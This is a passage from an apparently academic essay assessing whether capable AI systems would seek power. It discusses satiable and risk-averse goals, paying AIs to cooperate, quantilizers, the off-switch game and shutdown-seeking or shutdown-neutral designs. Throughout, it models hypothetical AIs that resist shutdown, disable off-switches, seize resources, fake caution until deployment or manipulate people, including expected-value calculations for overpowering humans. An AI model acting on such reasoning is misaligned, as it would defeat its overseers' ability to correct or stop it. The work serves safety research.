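Even absolute power, in this sense, need not reduce anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that they would all accept any topping one of them suggested. Each of them could bring about any outcome, so they all have absolute power at once. He thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, but he leaves it to others to work out when seeking power means disempowering somebody else. His propositions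 therefore don't establish the catastrophic claim.

### Where Tarsney and Gallow differ

Gallow concludes that the thesis is mostly false, while Tarsney concludes that it contains some truth. Tarsney doesn't test his propositions in grand-world decisions, where no outcome can follow from two different acts, but the definitions are precise enough that we can.

In a grand world, getting A from the first branch and getting A from the second are different outcomes. The two branches then have no lottery in common, so neither can include the other. The same is true of any two acts the agent is choosing between, so inclusion and interiority never rank them, and Propositions 1 and 2 remain true but never apply. Neither branch can give the agent absolute power, since taking one rules out every outcome in which the agent took the other. Tarsney acknowledges that absolute power may be impossible if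 we distinguish outcomes finely enough.

There are now three outcomes: A from the smaller branch, A from the larger branch, and B from the larger branch. Permuted inclusion still holds, because we can relabel the first outcome as the second, so the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one. By symmetry, each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Two of the three are in the larger branch, so if there are no ties, the agent takes that branch 2/3 of the time.

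Gallow's own prize game gives the same answer when there are three prizes and Sia can take the first or wait and choose between the other two. So the grand-world assumption removes the overlap but only weakens the tendency, reducing the chance from 75 to about 67 per cent.

Which figure is better depends on how much the agent cares about the way it gets A. Suppose that besides valuing A and B, it has a slight preference for one branch, and is equally likely to favour either. This preference breaks the ties, and the chance of taking the larger branch stays close to 75 per cent. As the preference becomes stronger, the chance falls towards 50 per cent. Tarsney suggests something similar about agents with preferences about their own actions. He thinks that as long as we know nothing about those preferences, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. This would rule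 out absolute convergence but might leave the weaker kinds intact.

Gallow's and Tarsney's positive results are therefore closer than their conclusions suggest. They still differ partly because Gallow's best-known result compares one act or plan with another and finds them evenly matched, whereas Tarsney compares everything the agent could do after one first step with everything it could do after another. A reader of Gallow's draft had asked for a comparison of first steps, and Tarsney's framework provides one.

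Gallow and Tarsney also make different assumptions about desires. Gallow assumes that any set of desires is as likely as its mirror image, which rules out a population in which nearly everyone is easy to please. With this extra assumption, he can predict some choices that Tarsney has to leave open. For example, if the three outcomes in the table have independent utilities, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the agent prefers to rule out an outcome two times out of three.

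Counting options can also mislead. Suppose one branch contains two certain prizes and the other contains a hundred lotteries, each spread so thinly over different outcomes that almost any agent would value it at about the average. Under Gallow's conditions, there is about a 75 per cent chance that at least one of the two prizes is better than average, so the agent usually takes the branch with fewer options. Tarsney's rankings avoid this error because they make no prediction when neither branch contains a copy of the other.

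The main disagreement is about survival and resources. Gallow used Russian roulette to show that an agent could risk its life for the sake of more choices, but that result depends on the grand-world assumption. If Sia cares only about whether she ends up alive or dead, she takes the safe option when she prefers to live and pulls the trigger when she prefers to die, so each option has a 50 per cent chance. Pulling the trigger becomes much more likely only when she might also want, say, to survive exactly three pulls. Most agents people would build presumably wouldn't care about that, but someone who claims to know nothing about Sia's desires can't rule it out.

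To argue from power to survival, Tarsney assumes that a living agent could do nothing and get what a dead one gets. To argue from power to resources, he assumes that having more resources rules out nothing the agent might want. Gallow chooses decisions in which assumptions like these fail. Neither shows how often such assumptions hold in the situations a capable AI system would face.

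## Agents whose goals can be filled

A satiable goal is one that a limited amount of resources can fill, or nearly fill. Extra resources may be worth so little to an agent with such a goal that it won't take a risk to get them, even if, as Tarsney assumes, having more resources rules out nothing the agent might want. Someone who has just had dinner could eat a second one, but she won't break into a restaurant for it. If most capable systems had satiable goals, resources could be useful to nearly all of them, in line with the usefulness claim, while few pursued resources on the scale that the catastrophic claim requires.

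### When more is worth little

The simplest case is a goal with a cap. In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon considers agents that want up to n copies of some genome. If n is small, the agent prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10 per cent chance of all of it, because a trillionth is enough for n copies. If n is as many copies as the universe can hold, the agent takes the gamble. If n is far larger than that, the agent may stake everything on a tiny chance that some strange physics gives access to vastly more resources. Owning the whole universe might not make it much better at physics experiments than owning a small part, so this agent may not be keen on the 10 per cent gamble either.

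Salamon mentions an argument that most AI systems one could design value extra resources less and less in this way. Like other claims about most goals, this depends on the measure used over goals. Strange physics aside, if a trillionth of the universe is enough for 10^40 copies, the agent gambles only when n is above 10^41. About half of these agents take the safe trillionth if n is equally likely to have any number of digits from 1 to 80, but almost none do if n is equally likely to be any whole number up to 10^80.

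A deadline works differently, because the agent runs out of time to use what it gathers. Gallow imagines that Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Improving her mind, developing new technology or repurposing your atoms would delay the milk, so it would be irrational for her to do any of these things. She might still take a stranger's bicycle if that got the milk to you sooner. Russell's coffee robot has almost the same errand, yet it disables the human who might interfere. A short task removes most of the reason to accumulate resources, but the agent still has a reason to avoid being stopped before it finishes.

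An agent might also care very little about the future. Salamon compares such an agent to an addicted rat that never thinks beyond the next press of a lever, and so never plans an escape. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent gains by confronting people only if it puts enough weight on the future and would lose little from a confrontation relative to the risk of shutdown.

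A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a system earns 1 unit of reward per step, starting now, and after each step there is a 10 per cent chance that people will shut it down permanently. If it overpowers them, that chance drops to zero. With a discount rate γ of 0.5, the system expects about 1.8 units if it leaves people alone and 2 if it overpowers them, so it would give up at most about 0.2 units to overpower them. With γ at 0.99, the totals are about 9 and 100, and it would give up as much as about 90.

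Salamon admits that this kind of short-sightedness is hard to build in. If designers use a clock to measure the delay, the system may hack the clock. A system that cares only about the next few seconds would also be less useful, because it has no reason to start a project that takes a month, and developers increasingly want systems that can finish such projects.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) distinguishes open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. It argues, against Sharadin, that extreme amounts of resources or power would promote many open-ended goals better than moderate amounts. Sharadin's example of buying a stick of gum doesn't count against this, because that goal is closed-ended. The disagreement is therefore partly about which kind of goal capable systems will have.

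### What an agent would risk for more

Suppose an agent holds 50 units of resources and can try to get 100. The attempt fails with probability c, and if it fails the agent loses everything. Set the utility of having nothing at 0. The agent tries if

(1 − c) × u(100) > u(50)

which is the same as c < 1 − u(50)/u(100). The answer depends heavily on the shape of the utility function:

| Utility of r units | u(50) | u(100) | The agent tries if c is below |
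|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: r | 50 | 100 | 50% |
| Steeply falling returns: 1 − e^(−r/10) | 0.99326 | 0.99995 | about 0.67% |
| Capped at 50 units | 50 | 50 | It never tries |

The agent with steeply falling returns always prefers more to less, so the usefulness claim is true of it. But its first 50 units gave it more than 99 per cent of the utility it could ever have, so it won't risk losing them to get more unless success is nearly certain.

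This caution depends on what the agent already has. If the same agent has only 5 units and can try for 10, it accepts a risk of up to about 38 per cent. If it has nothing, it will try no matter the odds. A satiable goal therefore makes an agent cautious only once the goal is mostly filled, or once the agent expects somebody to fill it.

### Making sure

Bostrom's 2014 book contains the main reply to the capped-agent argument. He imagines an AI told to make a fixed number of paperclips, say a million. The AI can never be certain that it has succeeded, because it might have miscounted or its sensors might be faulty. So it goes on making spare paperclips, or builds better instruments to inspect the ones it has. The cap limits how many paperclips the AI wants, but the AI still tries to maximize the probability that it has made that many.

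Suppose an agent has a 0.99 probability of achieving its capped goal with the resources it has, and more resources would raise that to 0.999. If a failed attempt to get them would ruin the goal, the attempt is worthwhile when

(1 − c) × 0.999 > 0.99

which means that c is below about 0.9 per cent. This is slightly more risk than the agent with steeply falling returns would accept. So the cap doesn't stop the agent altogether, as the table suggested, but it does make the agent far more cautious than one with linear utility.

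For a very capable agent, c may be tiny. If a system could take over a country's factories with a one-in-a-million chance of failure, a threshold of 0.9 per cent, or even 0.01 per cent, would not protect anyone. But greater capability should also make the system better at its original task. If it is already 99.9999 per cent sure that the paperclips exist, becoming completely certain would justify a risk of only about one in a million. The result depends on whether the danger of the attempt shrinks faster than the doubt that resources could remove. Some doubts, such as a suspicion that its own reasoning is faulty, will remain whatever the agent acquires.

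The calculation also assumes that the agent would fail to achieve its goal if the attempt failed, which may be too favourable to the critics. Suppose the million paperclips are already in a warehouse, and nobody would melt them down to punish the AI. The AI then has a 99 per cent chance of achieving its goal even if the attempt fails, and a 99.9 per cent chance if it succeeds. The attempt is therefore worthwhile unless it is certain to fail, whereas an agent halfway through its work could have more to lose by failing.

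However, an agent in this position has almost nothing to gain either, so a very slight reason not to act would stop it. If it valued saving electricity even a hundredth as much as the paperclips, it would leave the factories alone, since the attempt adds at most 0.009 to the probability that its goal is met. Bostrom's reply is strongest for an agent that cares about only one thing.

A goal can also be limited in amount but not in duration. An agent that wants one particular vase to stay intact forever needs hardly any material for the vase itself, but it could use almost unlimited resources to guard it.

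### Stopping at "good enough"

Bostrom's AI causes trouble because it maximises a probability, so one possible fix is to build an agent that doesn't maximise anything. A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) gives the example of a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips. It meets the target once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten, because the expected count is then 0.9 × 10 = 9. It doesn't try to make more or keep recounting the ones it has.

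The agent in this example aims for a level of *expected* utility. Armstrong points out that an agent content with a certain level of utility is just a maximiser with a bounded utility function, and Bostrom's reply applies to that agent.

Armstrong argues that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can very easily reach its target by becoming a maximiser. A maximiser takes the best option at every later choice, while a satisficer sometimes takes a worse one. So, by the satisficer's own utility function, handing its future choices to a maximiser will generally do at least as well as keeping them. If the satisficer has any acceptable plan, becoming a maximiser that carries out that plan should be acceptable too.

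The argument is sound, but it doesn't justify the word "want" in Armstrong's title. A satisficer that can reach its target by ordinary work has no reason to prefer rewriting itself, because both options are good enough. Armstrong shows that becoming a maximiser would be useful to a satisficer, not that a satisficer would try to become one. The real weakness of satisficers is that their definition doesn't settle which acceptable option they will take. A satisficer may take the first one it thinks of, which could be to build something that will do whatever it takes, since that plan works for many targets.

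A target for expected utility doesn't make an agent cautious either. A one-in-a-million chance of a hundred million paperclips has an expected value of 100, so the satisficer with a target of 9 would accept it.

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) specifies how the agent chooses among good options. A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which assigns a probability to each action it might take. This could describe, for instance, how likely a human worker would be to take each action. The quantilizer then does the following:

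1. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
2. It keeps the best ones, until they account for a fraction q of the total probability.
3. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

If q is 1 per cent, the quantilizer acts roughly as the worker would on the best of a hundred attempts. Keeping only the top 1 per cent multiplies the probability of each surviving action by about 100, and can't multiply it by more. This gives a guarantee:

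P(disaster with the quantilizer) ≤ P(disaster with the base distribution) / q

If a human worker would cause a disaster one time in a million, the quantilizer does so at most one time in 10,000. This guarantee, which has no counterpart for a satisficer, holds for any kind of harm, including kinds nobody thought to write down.

But the guarantee depends on the base distribution, so the developers must have one that is safe to imitate. The risk can also add up: over 10,000 independent decisions, a one in 10,000 chance of disaster each time becomes about a 63 per cent chance of at least one. Lowering q makes the quantilizer more capable but weakens the guarantee, and when q is close to zero it is practically a maximiser. A quantilizer also can't reliably do anything that the human worker would almost never do, which may be what people wanted a superhuman system for. In reply to a reader who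 had raised the idea, the research organisation Forethought said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Systems that would settle for a payment

Another approach is to keep the maximiser but try to give it steeply diminishing returns from resources. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested building systems that can be satisfied with few resources. In an example from Salamon's talk, a young AI in a box has an 80 per cent chance of taking over the universe if it tries to escape and a 20 per cent chance of being caught and shut down. It stays in the box if cooperating brings a certain reward that gives it more than 80 per cent of the utility that the universe would.

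Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, develops this into a proposal for AI companies. They recommend training systems to approximate the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the system's wealth in dollars and α sets how quickly the returns fall. The agent with steeply falling returns in the table has a function of the same form.

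Suppose α is 0.01, and a misaligned system estimates a 50 per cent chance of taking over the universe if it rebels and a 51 per cent chance that people will keep their promise to pay it for cooperating. It gets nothing if the rebellion fails or people break their promise. A payment worth about $394 is enough to make it cooperate, or roughly 10 cents a day if it discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year. At the same odds, a system with linear utility would need about 98 per cent of the universe, since 0.5/0.51 is about 0.98.

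The value of α needn't be exact. If it is 10,000 times smaller, the system is almost indifferent between $1,000 for certain and an even chance of $2,001, yet a payment of about $3.94 million still stops it from rebelling. If α is too large, the system might steal $10 with near certainty instead of working for a larger but less certain wage.

The proposal relies on the usefulness claim, because developers would offer a system money without knowing what it wants. Forethought says that payment makes instrumental convergence work in our favour. If Thornley and MacAskill are right, a system can have every convergent instrumental goal on Bostrom's list and still prefer earning a small salary to going to war.

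A version of Bostrom's reply applies here. An agent with steeply falling returns has little to gain from more success, but it may have a lot to lose, so it might seize control to protect itself. Thornley and MacAskill consider an AI that wants blue paperclips to exist and hates red ones. There is a 20 per cent chance of a disaster that creates 2,000 red paperclips, and a successful rebellion would prevent it. Rebellion succeeds half the time, so it cuts the chance of disaster to 10 per cent. If the AI cooperates, the chance stays at 20 per cent, but 51 per cent of the time it will have its payment and can make some blue paperclips to compensate, which leaves a 9.8 per cent chance of an uncompensated disaster. The AI cooperates because its utility function makes uncompensated disasters matter much more than anything else.

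The example works only because the payment would still be useful after the disaster. If the disaster the AI fears is that people will cut off its payments, money it never receives can't reduce the harm. A promise that people can easily break is therefore worth much less to this AI than a payment it has already received.

Salamon and Forethought acknowledge that the proposal also stops working for extremely powerful systems. If a system is 99.9 per cent sure that it can take over, people would have to convince it that they are even more certain to pay. Thornley and MacAskill answer that weaker systems will probably come first, and that any given system will be weaker earlier in its training. People could pay these weaker systems to reveal any misalignment or to help with safety research, but only for a limited period, so the plan depends on using that period well.

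In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research suggests that training may produce systems that want a high score from whatever grades their work. This preference is comparable to hunger, which didn't evolve to make people good. Almost anybody would lie or steal to avoid starving, but a person with enough to eat can be perfectly decent. Developers could satisfy this preference by giving the system its high score automatically, as long as they don't catch it undermining their control. A system that wanted nothing else would then try to take over only if it thought it was more likely to succeed than the developers were to keep their word.

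Some preferences, however, would be hard to satisfy. A system might want scores that change the version of itself that the company deploys, because these would give it lasting influence. Satisfying the easily satisfied preferences could also make a system with mixed motives worse. If 90 per cent of a system's motivation is a wish for high scores and 10 per cent is a wish for power, giving it high scores leaves power as its main remaining motive, although it would still not want to lose its scores by getting caught.

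### Will training produce satiable goals?

Most tasks that developers set are finite. Once a program passes its tests or a report is written, the training episode ends. Training rewards are often capped as well, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. A system that learned to want exactly this would have a satiable goal.

But training with pass-or-fail rewards can't distinguish between different attitudes to resources. Forethought notes that when only two rewards are possible, every agent does best by maximising its chance of the higher one, whether it values each extra unit as much as the last or less. A system that would stop once it had enough therefore behaves just like one that wants as much as it can get. Pass-or-fail rewards also encourage the behaviour in Bostrom's reply, since a system that raises its chance of passing from 0.99 to 0.999 gets more reward on average.

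Training may produce agents that are harder to satisfy. Thornley and MacAskill think that developers will increasingly train systems on tasks with degrees of success, such as running a business, where more profit is always better. Many tasks also require a system to gather resources along the way, so training may strengthen a general tendency to do so. Finally, developers don't want a lazy system. Redwood Research worries that a system whose preferences are already satisfied might give up after its code fails a few tests. Developers could train it to keep trying, but it might then stop finding the payment satisfying.

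Developers may be able to deliberately train AI systems to have satiable preferences. Forethought argues that risk aversion is easier to teach than obedience, because it is easy to check whether a system has chosen the right gamble but hard to check whether millions of lines of code do what somebody asked. It also doesn't matter much if the system ends up wanting paperclips, provided it wants them in a way that makes it cautious about resources. Thornley and MacAskill cite an experiment in which researchers trained GPT-4o to choose cautiously between gambles using only 32 examples.

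The harder problem is whether caution about small sums carries over to an opportunity to take over the world, which nobody can safely offer in training. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained small language models to be cautious when the stakes were low and tested them on astronomically large ones. Before training, their main model, Qwen3-8B, chose a safe option called "Cooperate" 2 per cent of the time. Training raised this to about 70 per cent with the best methods and 52 per cent with another. Adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, instead of training it, raised it to 39 per cent. They found similar effects in four other models.

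This is better evidence than an armchair argument about which goals are natural, and it shows that caution can carry over to much higher stakes. But a system that turns down the universe seven times out of ten is not safe, and Zhang and colleagues say that the method isn't yet consistent enough to rely on. The gambles were also only described in text, and a model that answers a question about a billion galaxies cautiously might behave differently when it has a real chance to escape its developers' control.

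A capable system that already wanted enormous resources could also fake caution until it was deployed. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but hope that developers can teach a system risk aversion before it understands its situation well enough to pretend. No one knows whether developers can do this in time.

Ordinary training therefore gives no strong reason to expect that most systems will have satiable goals, or that most won't. This is a bigger problem for the catastrophic claim than for Carlsmith's argument, which could succeed even if only some deployed systems wanted more than anyone could safely give them. Even then, the satiable systems might help by monitoring the others, which Forethought suggests paying them to do.

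## Agents held back by other values, rules or costs

An agent can want more resources, have a good chance of getting them, and still not take them. Someone who would like her neighbour's car might not take it because she cares about the neighbour, because she never steals, or because she would probably go to prison. An AI system could similarly be held back by its other values, by rules or preferences that exclude certain means, or by penalties that others impose. These constraints fail under different conditions, so a critic who relies on one has to show that it would hold.

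### Wanting money without robbing a bank

Thorstad is sure that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He might sometimes compromise these values, but he wouldn't abandon them for a large gain. This example goes further than Gallow's philosopher who doesn't try to become a billionaire, because Thorstad would refuse even if he were certain to succeed.

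Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, argues that something can help with one of an agent's goals and still be bad for its goals as a whole. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know all its goals and how much weight each one has. He adds that an existential catastrophe would get in the way of many final goals. For example, a system whose goal was to run a popular video service would lose its viewers.

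But having many goals doesn't by itself restrain an agent. If a system's goals are to get more paperclips, stamps and digits of pi, robbing a bank helps with all three. Thorstad doesn't rob banks because some of his goals concern the people he would harm. A defender of the thesis can reply that an AI system might have no such goals.

Thorstad describes two ways in which an agent's values could be bad enough to support the catastrophic claim:

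- *Catastrophic underweighting.* The agent thinks some kinds of human disempowerment are much less bad than it should.
- *Rapid swamping.* The agent values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh the badness of disempowering humanity.

Suppose an agent should count disempowering humanity as a loss of 1,000,000, and it values the paperclips it could make by seizing the world's factories at 5,000. If it counts the full loss, it leaves the factories alone. If it counts the loss as only 1,000, it seizes them because of underweighting. If it counts the full loss but values the paperclips at 2,000,000, it seizes them because of swamping. Valuing green tea slightly too much wouldn't normally cause either problem.

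Whether an agent's goal swamps its other values depends on what the agent can achieve, as well as on the values themselves. A system that can run only one factory might never face a gain large enough to outweigh its concern for people. If it later becomes able to run every factory, the same values could lead it to seize them all. A capped goal can prevent this if the cap is low enough, but it doesn't restrain an agent that hardly cares about people.

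Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, also questions how much power an agent would want. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always try to get more. Svarc suggests that more capable agents may have more varied goals, which could include deferring to humans, avoiding violent conflict or respecting procedures. He admits that this is speculative. His point shows that an argument for catastrophe has to account for an agent's other goals, but it doesn't show that those goals will be benign.

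### An agent that is unsure what people want

Russell's coffee robot disables the human who might switch it off, but Russell also helped develop a design meant to avoid this. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that wants to do whatever is best for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or tell the human what it plans to do and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

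Suppose the robot thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its plan is worth 10 to the human and a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Being off is worth 0. If the human always makes the right decision, the robot's expected utilities are:

EU(act now) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−10) = 8

EU(switch itself off) = 0

EU(wait) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

In the off-switch game, the robot does best by waiting, because the human will stop the plan only if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem about free information that Tarsney also used. The human's decision provides the information, so a robot that seeks information has a reason to leave its off-switch alone.

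This works only if the robot treats the human's decision as evidence about what is good. If it treats being switched off as a random event, waiting can't be better than its best alternative.

The main difficulty is that the robot has less reason to wait as it becomes more confident. If it is 99.9 per cent sure that its plan is good, waiting is better by only 0.01. Human error also makes waiting less valuable. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth 9 − 10*e*, so the robot waits only if *e* is below 10 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it is supposed to do, and giving the toddler an off-switch would be irresponsible. A very capable system might come to see adults in the same way.

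Later models have the same problem. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that the robot can't always trust the human to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain. But as the example shows, some uncertainty may not be enough.

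The design also assumes that the robot's final goal is to do what is best for the human. A paperclip-making AI that is unsure how to make the most paperclips has no reason to ask whether people would like it to stop. So the off-switch game shows how a system with roughly the right goal could accept correction, but it doesn't show how developers could give it that goal.

### An agent that wants to be switched off

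Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, suggest giving a system a single final goal that people don't share, which is to shut down. Developers would put an obstacle in its way, for example by locking the shutdown button in a safe, and then give it access to the safe in return for useful work. The system would do the work for instrumental reasons, much as a person might do a dull job for the money.

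Bostrom's paperclip maker never stops making sure it has succeeded. An agent whose goal is to shut down largely avoids this problem, because once it has shut down it can't keep checking that it is off. Goldstein and Robinson add that a system perhaps couldn't wrongly believe that it had ceased to exist.

A shutdown-seeking agent is therefore a clear exception to self-preservation, but it may still seek power. If something prevents its shutdown, it has a reason to acquire whatever would remove the obstacle. Often the obstacle is a person, so the main worry is that the system would manipulate people into switching it off. It might produce disturbing pictures when asked for cute animals. Goldstein and Robinson reply that developers could shut it down, learn from the failure and build a better version. Developers could also discourage misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, which would leave the system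 on but with too little computing power to do anything.

That seems a good answer for disturbing pictures. It is weaker if the quickest way to get switched off is to cause a disaster, because people may not get a second attempt. Goldstein and Robinson accept that designing suitable obstacles for a superintelligent system might be impossible, but they think this would be hard to prove.

The design could also fail in other ways. A system might learn to value pressing the button instead of shutting down, and then it would disconnect the button and keep pressing it. It might also create other AI systems to help it finish its work. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make these helpers safe, because they could otherwise interfere with its own goal. But if its only goal is to be off, it has no reason to care what they do after it has shut down. And if the system finds an easy way to shut down,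 it won't do any useful work.

### An agent with no preference about how long it runs

Developers might instead try to build an agent that neither seeks nor resists shutdown, but this is hard. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves that agents meeting some seemingly harmless conditions will often try to prevent or cause their own shutdown, even when doing so requires a sacrifice. The problem is that an agent exactly indifferent between a short life and a long one will usually prefer the long one if it is made slightly better.

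Thorstad objects that in Thornley's model nobody has asked the agent to shut down. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up, but it drops them when he asks. Similarly, a request to shut down would be evidence to an AI system that carrying on might be disastrous, and a system that respected human preferences would also care that someone had asked. This is a fair objection if the agent cares about people, but Thornley wants a design that works even if the agent doesn't.

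In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have incomplete preferences. For example, you might have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, and still prefer mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. Ordinary utilities can't represent this, because pistachio would have to be exactly as good as two flavours that aren't equally good. Thornley's agent would likewise have no preference between a longer life and a shorter one, however good or bad either became, though it would have preferences between lives of the same length.

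His example is an agent that cares only about paperclips and knows that people want to shut it down. Resisting would cost it one paperclip but make it likely to run for longer:

| Choice | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) | 1.8 |

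An agent that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares only lives of the same length. Whether it runs for one step or two, it makes one more paperclip by allowing shutdown, so it doesn't resist. The design works in this case even though the agent's values are badly misaligned.

Thorstad compares the agent to a tax dodger. The tax dodger would be richer if he didn't pay, whether or not he goes to jail, but he forgets that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley had already answered a similar objection. The tax dodger makes a mistake because he would rather pay and stay free than keep his money and go to jail. Thornley's agent has no preference between a long life and a short one, so it isn't making a mistake by its own standard.

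However, the agent may be less useful to the people who use it. Thorstad describes a simple game in which an agent collects coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. An ordinary agent presses it to get more coins, but a fully neutral agent picks the longer game only half the time, however many more coins it could collect. Thornley expects capable agents to be uncertain about how long they will run, whatever they do, and in such cases they wouldn't choose at random. But they still wouldn't make even a small sacrifice to keep running, which might frustrate someone who wanted them to finish a job.

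The proof also requires that resisting shutdown hinder the agent's work. Suppose taking over a power station would let the agent make more paperclips however long it ran, and would also make the agent harder to switch off. Thornley's agent could then take the power station for the sake of the paperclips, because his design removes only survival as a reason for seeking power.

Another worry is that an agent with incomplete preferences could make a series of trades that leaves it paying for something it could have had for free. It might notice this and change its preferences. Thornley replies that the agent could avoid such trades by making a plan and sticking to it, as Gallow's resolute Sia does.

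*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines incomplete preferences with uncertainty about what humans want. Non-Archimedean utilities let one consideration outrank another no matter how much of the other is at stake. An agent that gave people's safety this priority wouldn't trade it for any number of paperclips, though it would need a correct understanding of safety.

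### Can training instil a constraint?

A constraint that works in theory is useful only if a real system learns it. Thornley notes that the problems that might give a system the wrong goals, such as mis-specified rewards and goal misgeneralisation, might also prevent it from learning an aversion to resisting shutdown. Similarly, developers who punish theft might teach a system only to avoid getting caught.

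Thornley thinks incomplete preferences would be easier to instil than an aversion to resisting shutdown because they are simpler. What counts as resistance depends on complicated human judgements. For example, manipulating a user to avoid shutdown counts, but avoiding shutdown by doing a good job doesn't. Having no preference between lives of different lengths doesn't require any such judgement.

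Svarc thinks the known examples of goal misgeneralisation are weak evidence for catastrophe. In one, a model learned to ask the user at least one question before solving an equation, even when it already had all the information it needed. The researchers who collected the examples had designed many of them to go wrong, and warned that readers can infer little from the collection about how often misgeneralisation happens in practice.

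Thorstad is more optimistic about what systems learn. He argues that language models learn general ideas such as theft, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake, even if it has never come across one. But as with training in risk aversion, it is harder to generalize to a situation where the system could gain a great deal and nobody could stop it.

### Trade, law and rivals

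The losses from fighting can restrain an agent that has no scruples. Suppose an AI system and humanity are equally strong and compete for resources worth 100. Fighting would destroy 20 and leave the winner with 80, so each side can expect 0.5 × 80 = 40. An even split would give each side 50. Trade could be better still if each side can make something the other wants.

Now suppose the system has a 99 per cent chance of winning and the fight would destroy only 1. It can expect 0.99 × 99, or about 98, from fighting, so an even split is no longer attractive. Both sides should still prefer some deals to fighting, such as 98.5 for the system and 1.5 for humanity. But people who accepted that deal would have lost almost everything without a fight. So a critic has to show that a powerful system would rather trade than seize, that people could get reasonable terms, and that the system would keep to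 them as it grew stronger.

Laws have the same weakness, since they deter an unscrupulous agent only if someone is strong enough to enforce them. Rivals of equal strength might constrain the agent for longer, because they can grow as it does. But if the rivals are other AI systems, they might agree to share the resources among themselves and leave people with nothing.

Bales and colleagues list several ways AI systems could gain a decisive advantage. They might be far more capable than people. They might also be numerous, since software is easy to copy, and a large population of cooperating systems could be powerful even if no single one was. Or people might voluntarily hand power to the systems because they are useful, as a military might do with its drones, which would leave little resistance to overcome. As an agent approaches absolute power, external deterrents matter less, and only its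 own values and rules can restrain it.

Svarc argues that conflict with a powerful agent doesn't necessarily end in destruction. Nation-states pursue long-term goals, favour some people over others and sometimes fight, but this alone doesn't show that powerful states will destroy humanity. Anyone who thinks they will should describe a mechanism, such as nuclear weapons and the psychology of the people who control them. Svarc is right to ask for a mechanism, but the comparison is only partly reassuring, because states need people to pay taxes and serve in their armies, while an AI system with its own factories and robots might not need people for anything.

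### What the thesis still predicts

Omohundro said that the drives will be present unless something counteracts them, so none of these agents refutes his claim, but they do limit how widely the thesis applies. If defenders can explain away every harmless system by saying that something must have counteracted its drives, the thesis becomes a tautology and predicts nothing.

To avoid this, a defender has to identify the constraints before seeing what the agent does. A doctor who says that a patient will recover unless there are complications has made a useful prediction if she can say what the complications are and test for them, but not if she counts anything that prevents recovery as a complication.

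Svarc proposes a sharper claim, Instrumental Power Risk, which is that for a wide range of goals a future AI system might plausibly have, pursuing power is the system's best chance of achieving what it wants all things considered, even if this destroys humanity. He thinks Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne need this claim for their argument and haven't defended it. Adding "all things considered" improves the claim because it then covers the system's other values. But the claim is still about what would be best for the system, so we would also need evidence that the system would recognise this and act on it. We would also have to decide which goals are plausible.

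A testable version would specify the systems, the means they would use, the instructions they had received and how much of their task they would give up. For example, the prediction might be that AI agents trained by current methods, given any of twenty unrelated tasks, will disable an off-switch more often if it would interrupt the task than if it would be used only afterwards. The prediction would be wrong if the agents disabled the switch equally often in both cases, or if the difference appeared in only one or two of the tasks.

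Comparing the two cases matters because an agent might disable its off-switch for reasons unrelated to its goal. An agent that resists shutdown because it needs to stay on to do its task should stop resisting once the task is done. If a language model is instead imitating stories about rogue machines, as Boudry suggests, it might still resist.

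## Experiments and incidents with AI systems

For years, critics could say that nobody had seen an AI system seek power in the way the thesis predicts. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites a systematic review that found strong evidence of systems exploiting badly specified rewards and growing evidence of goal misgeneralisation, but no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking. The suggested explanation is that the systems were not yet sophisticated enough. That may be right, but it doesn't support the thesis, because there would also have been no examples if the thesis were false.

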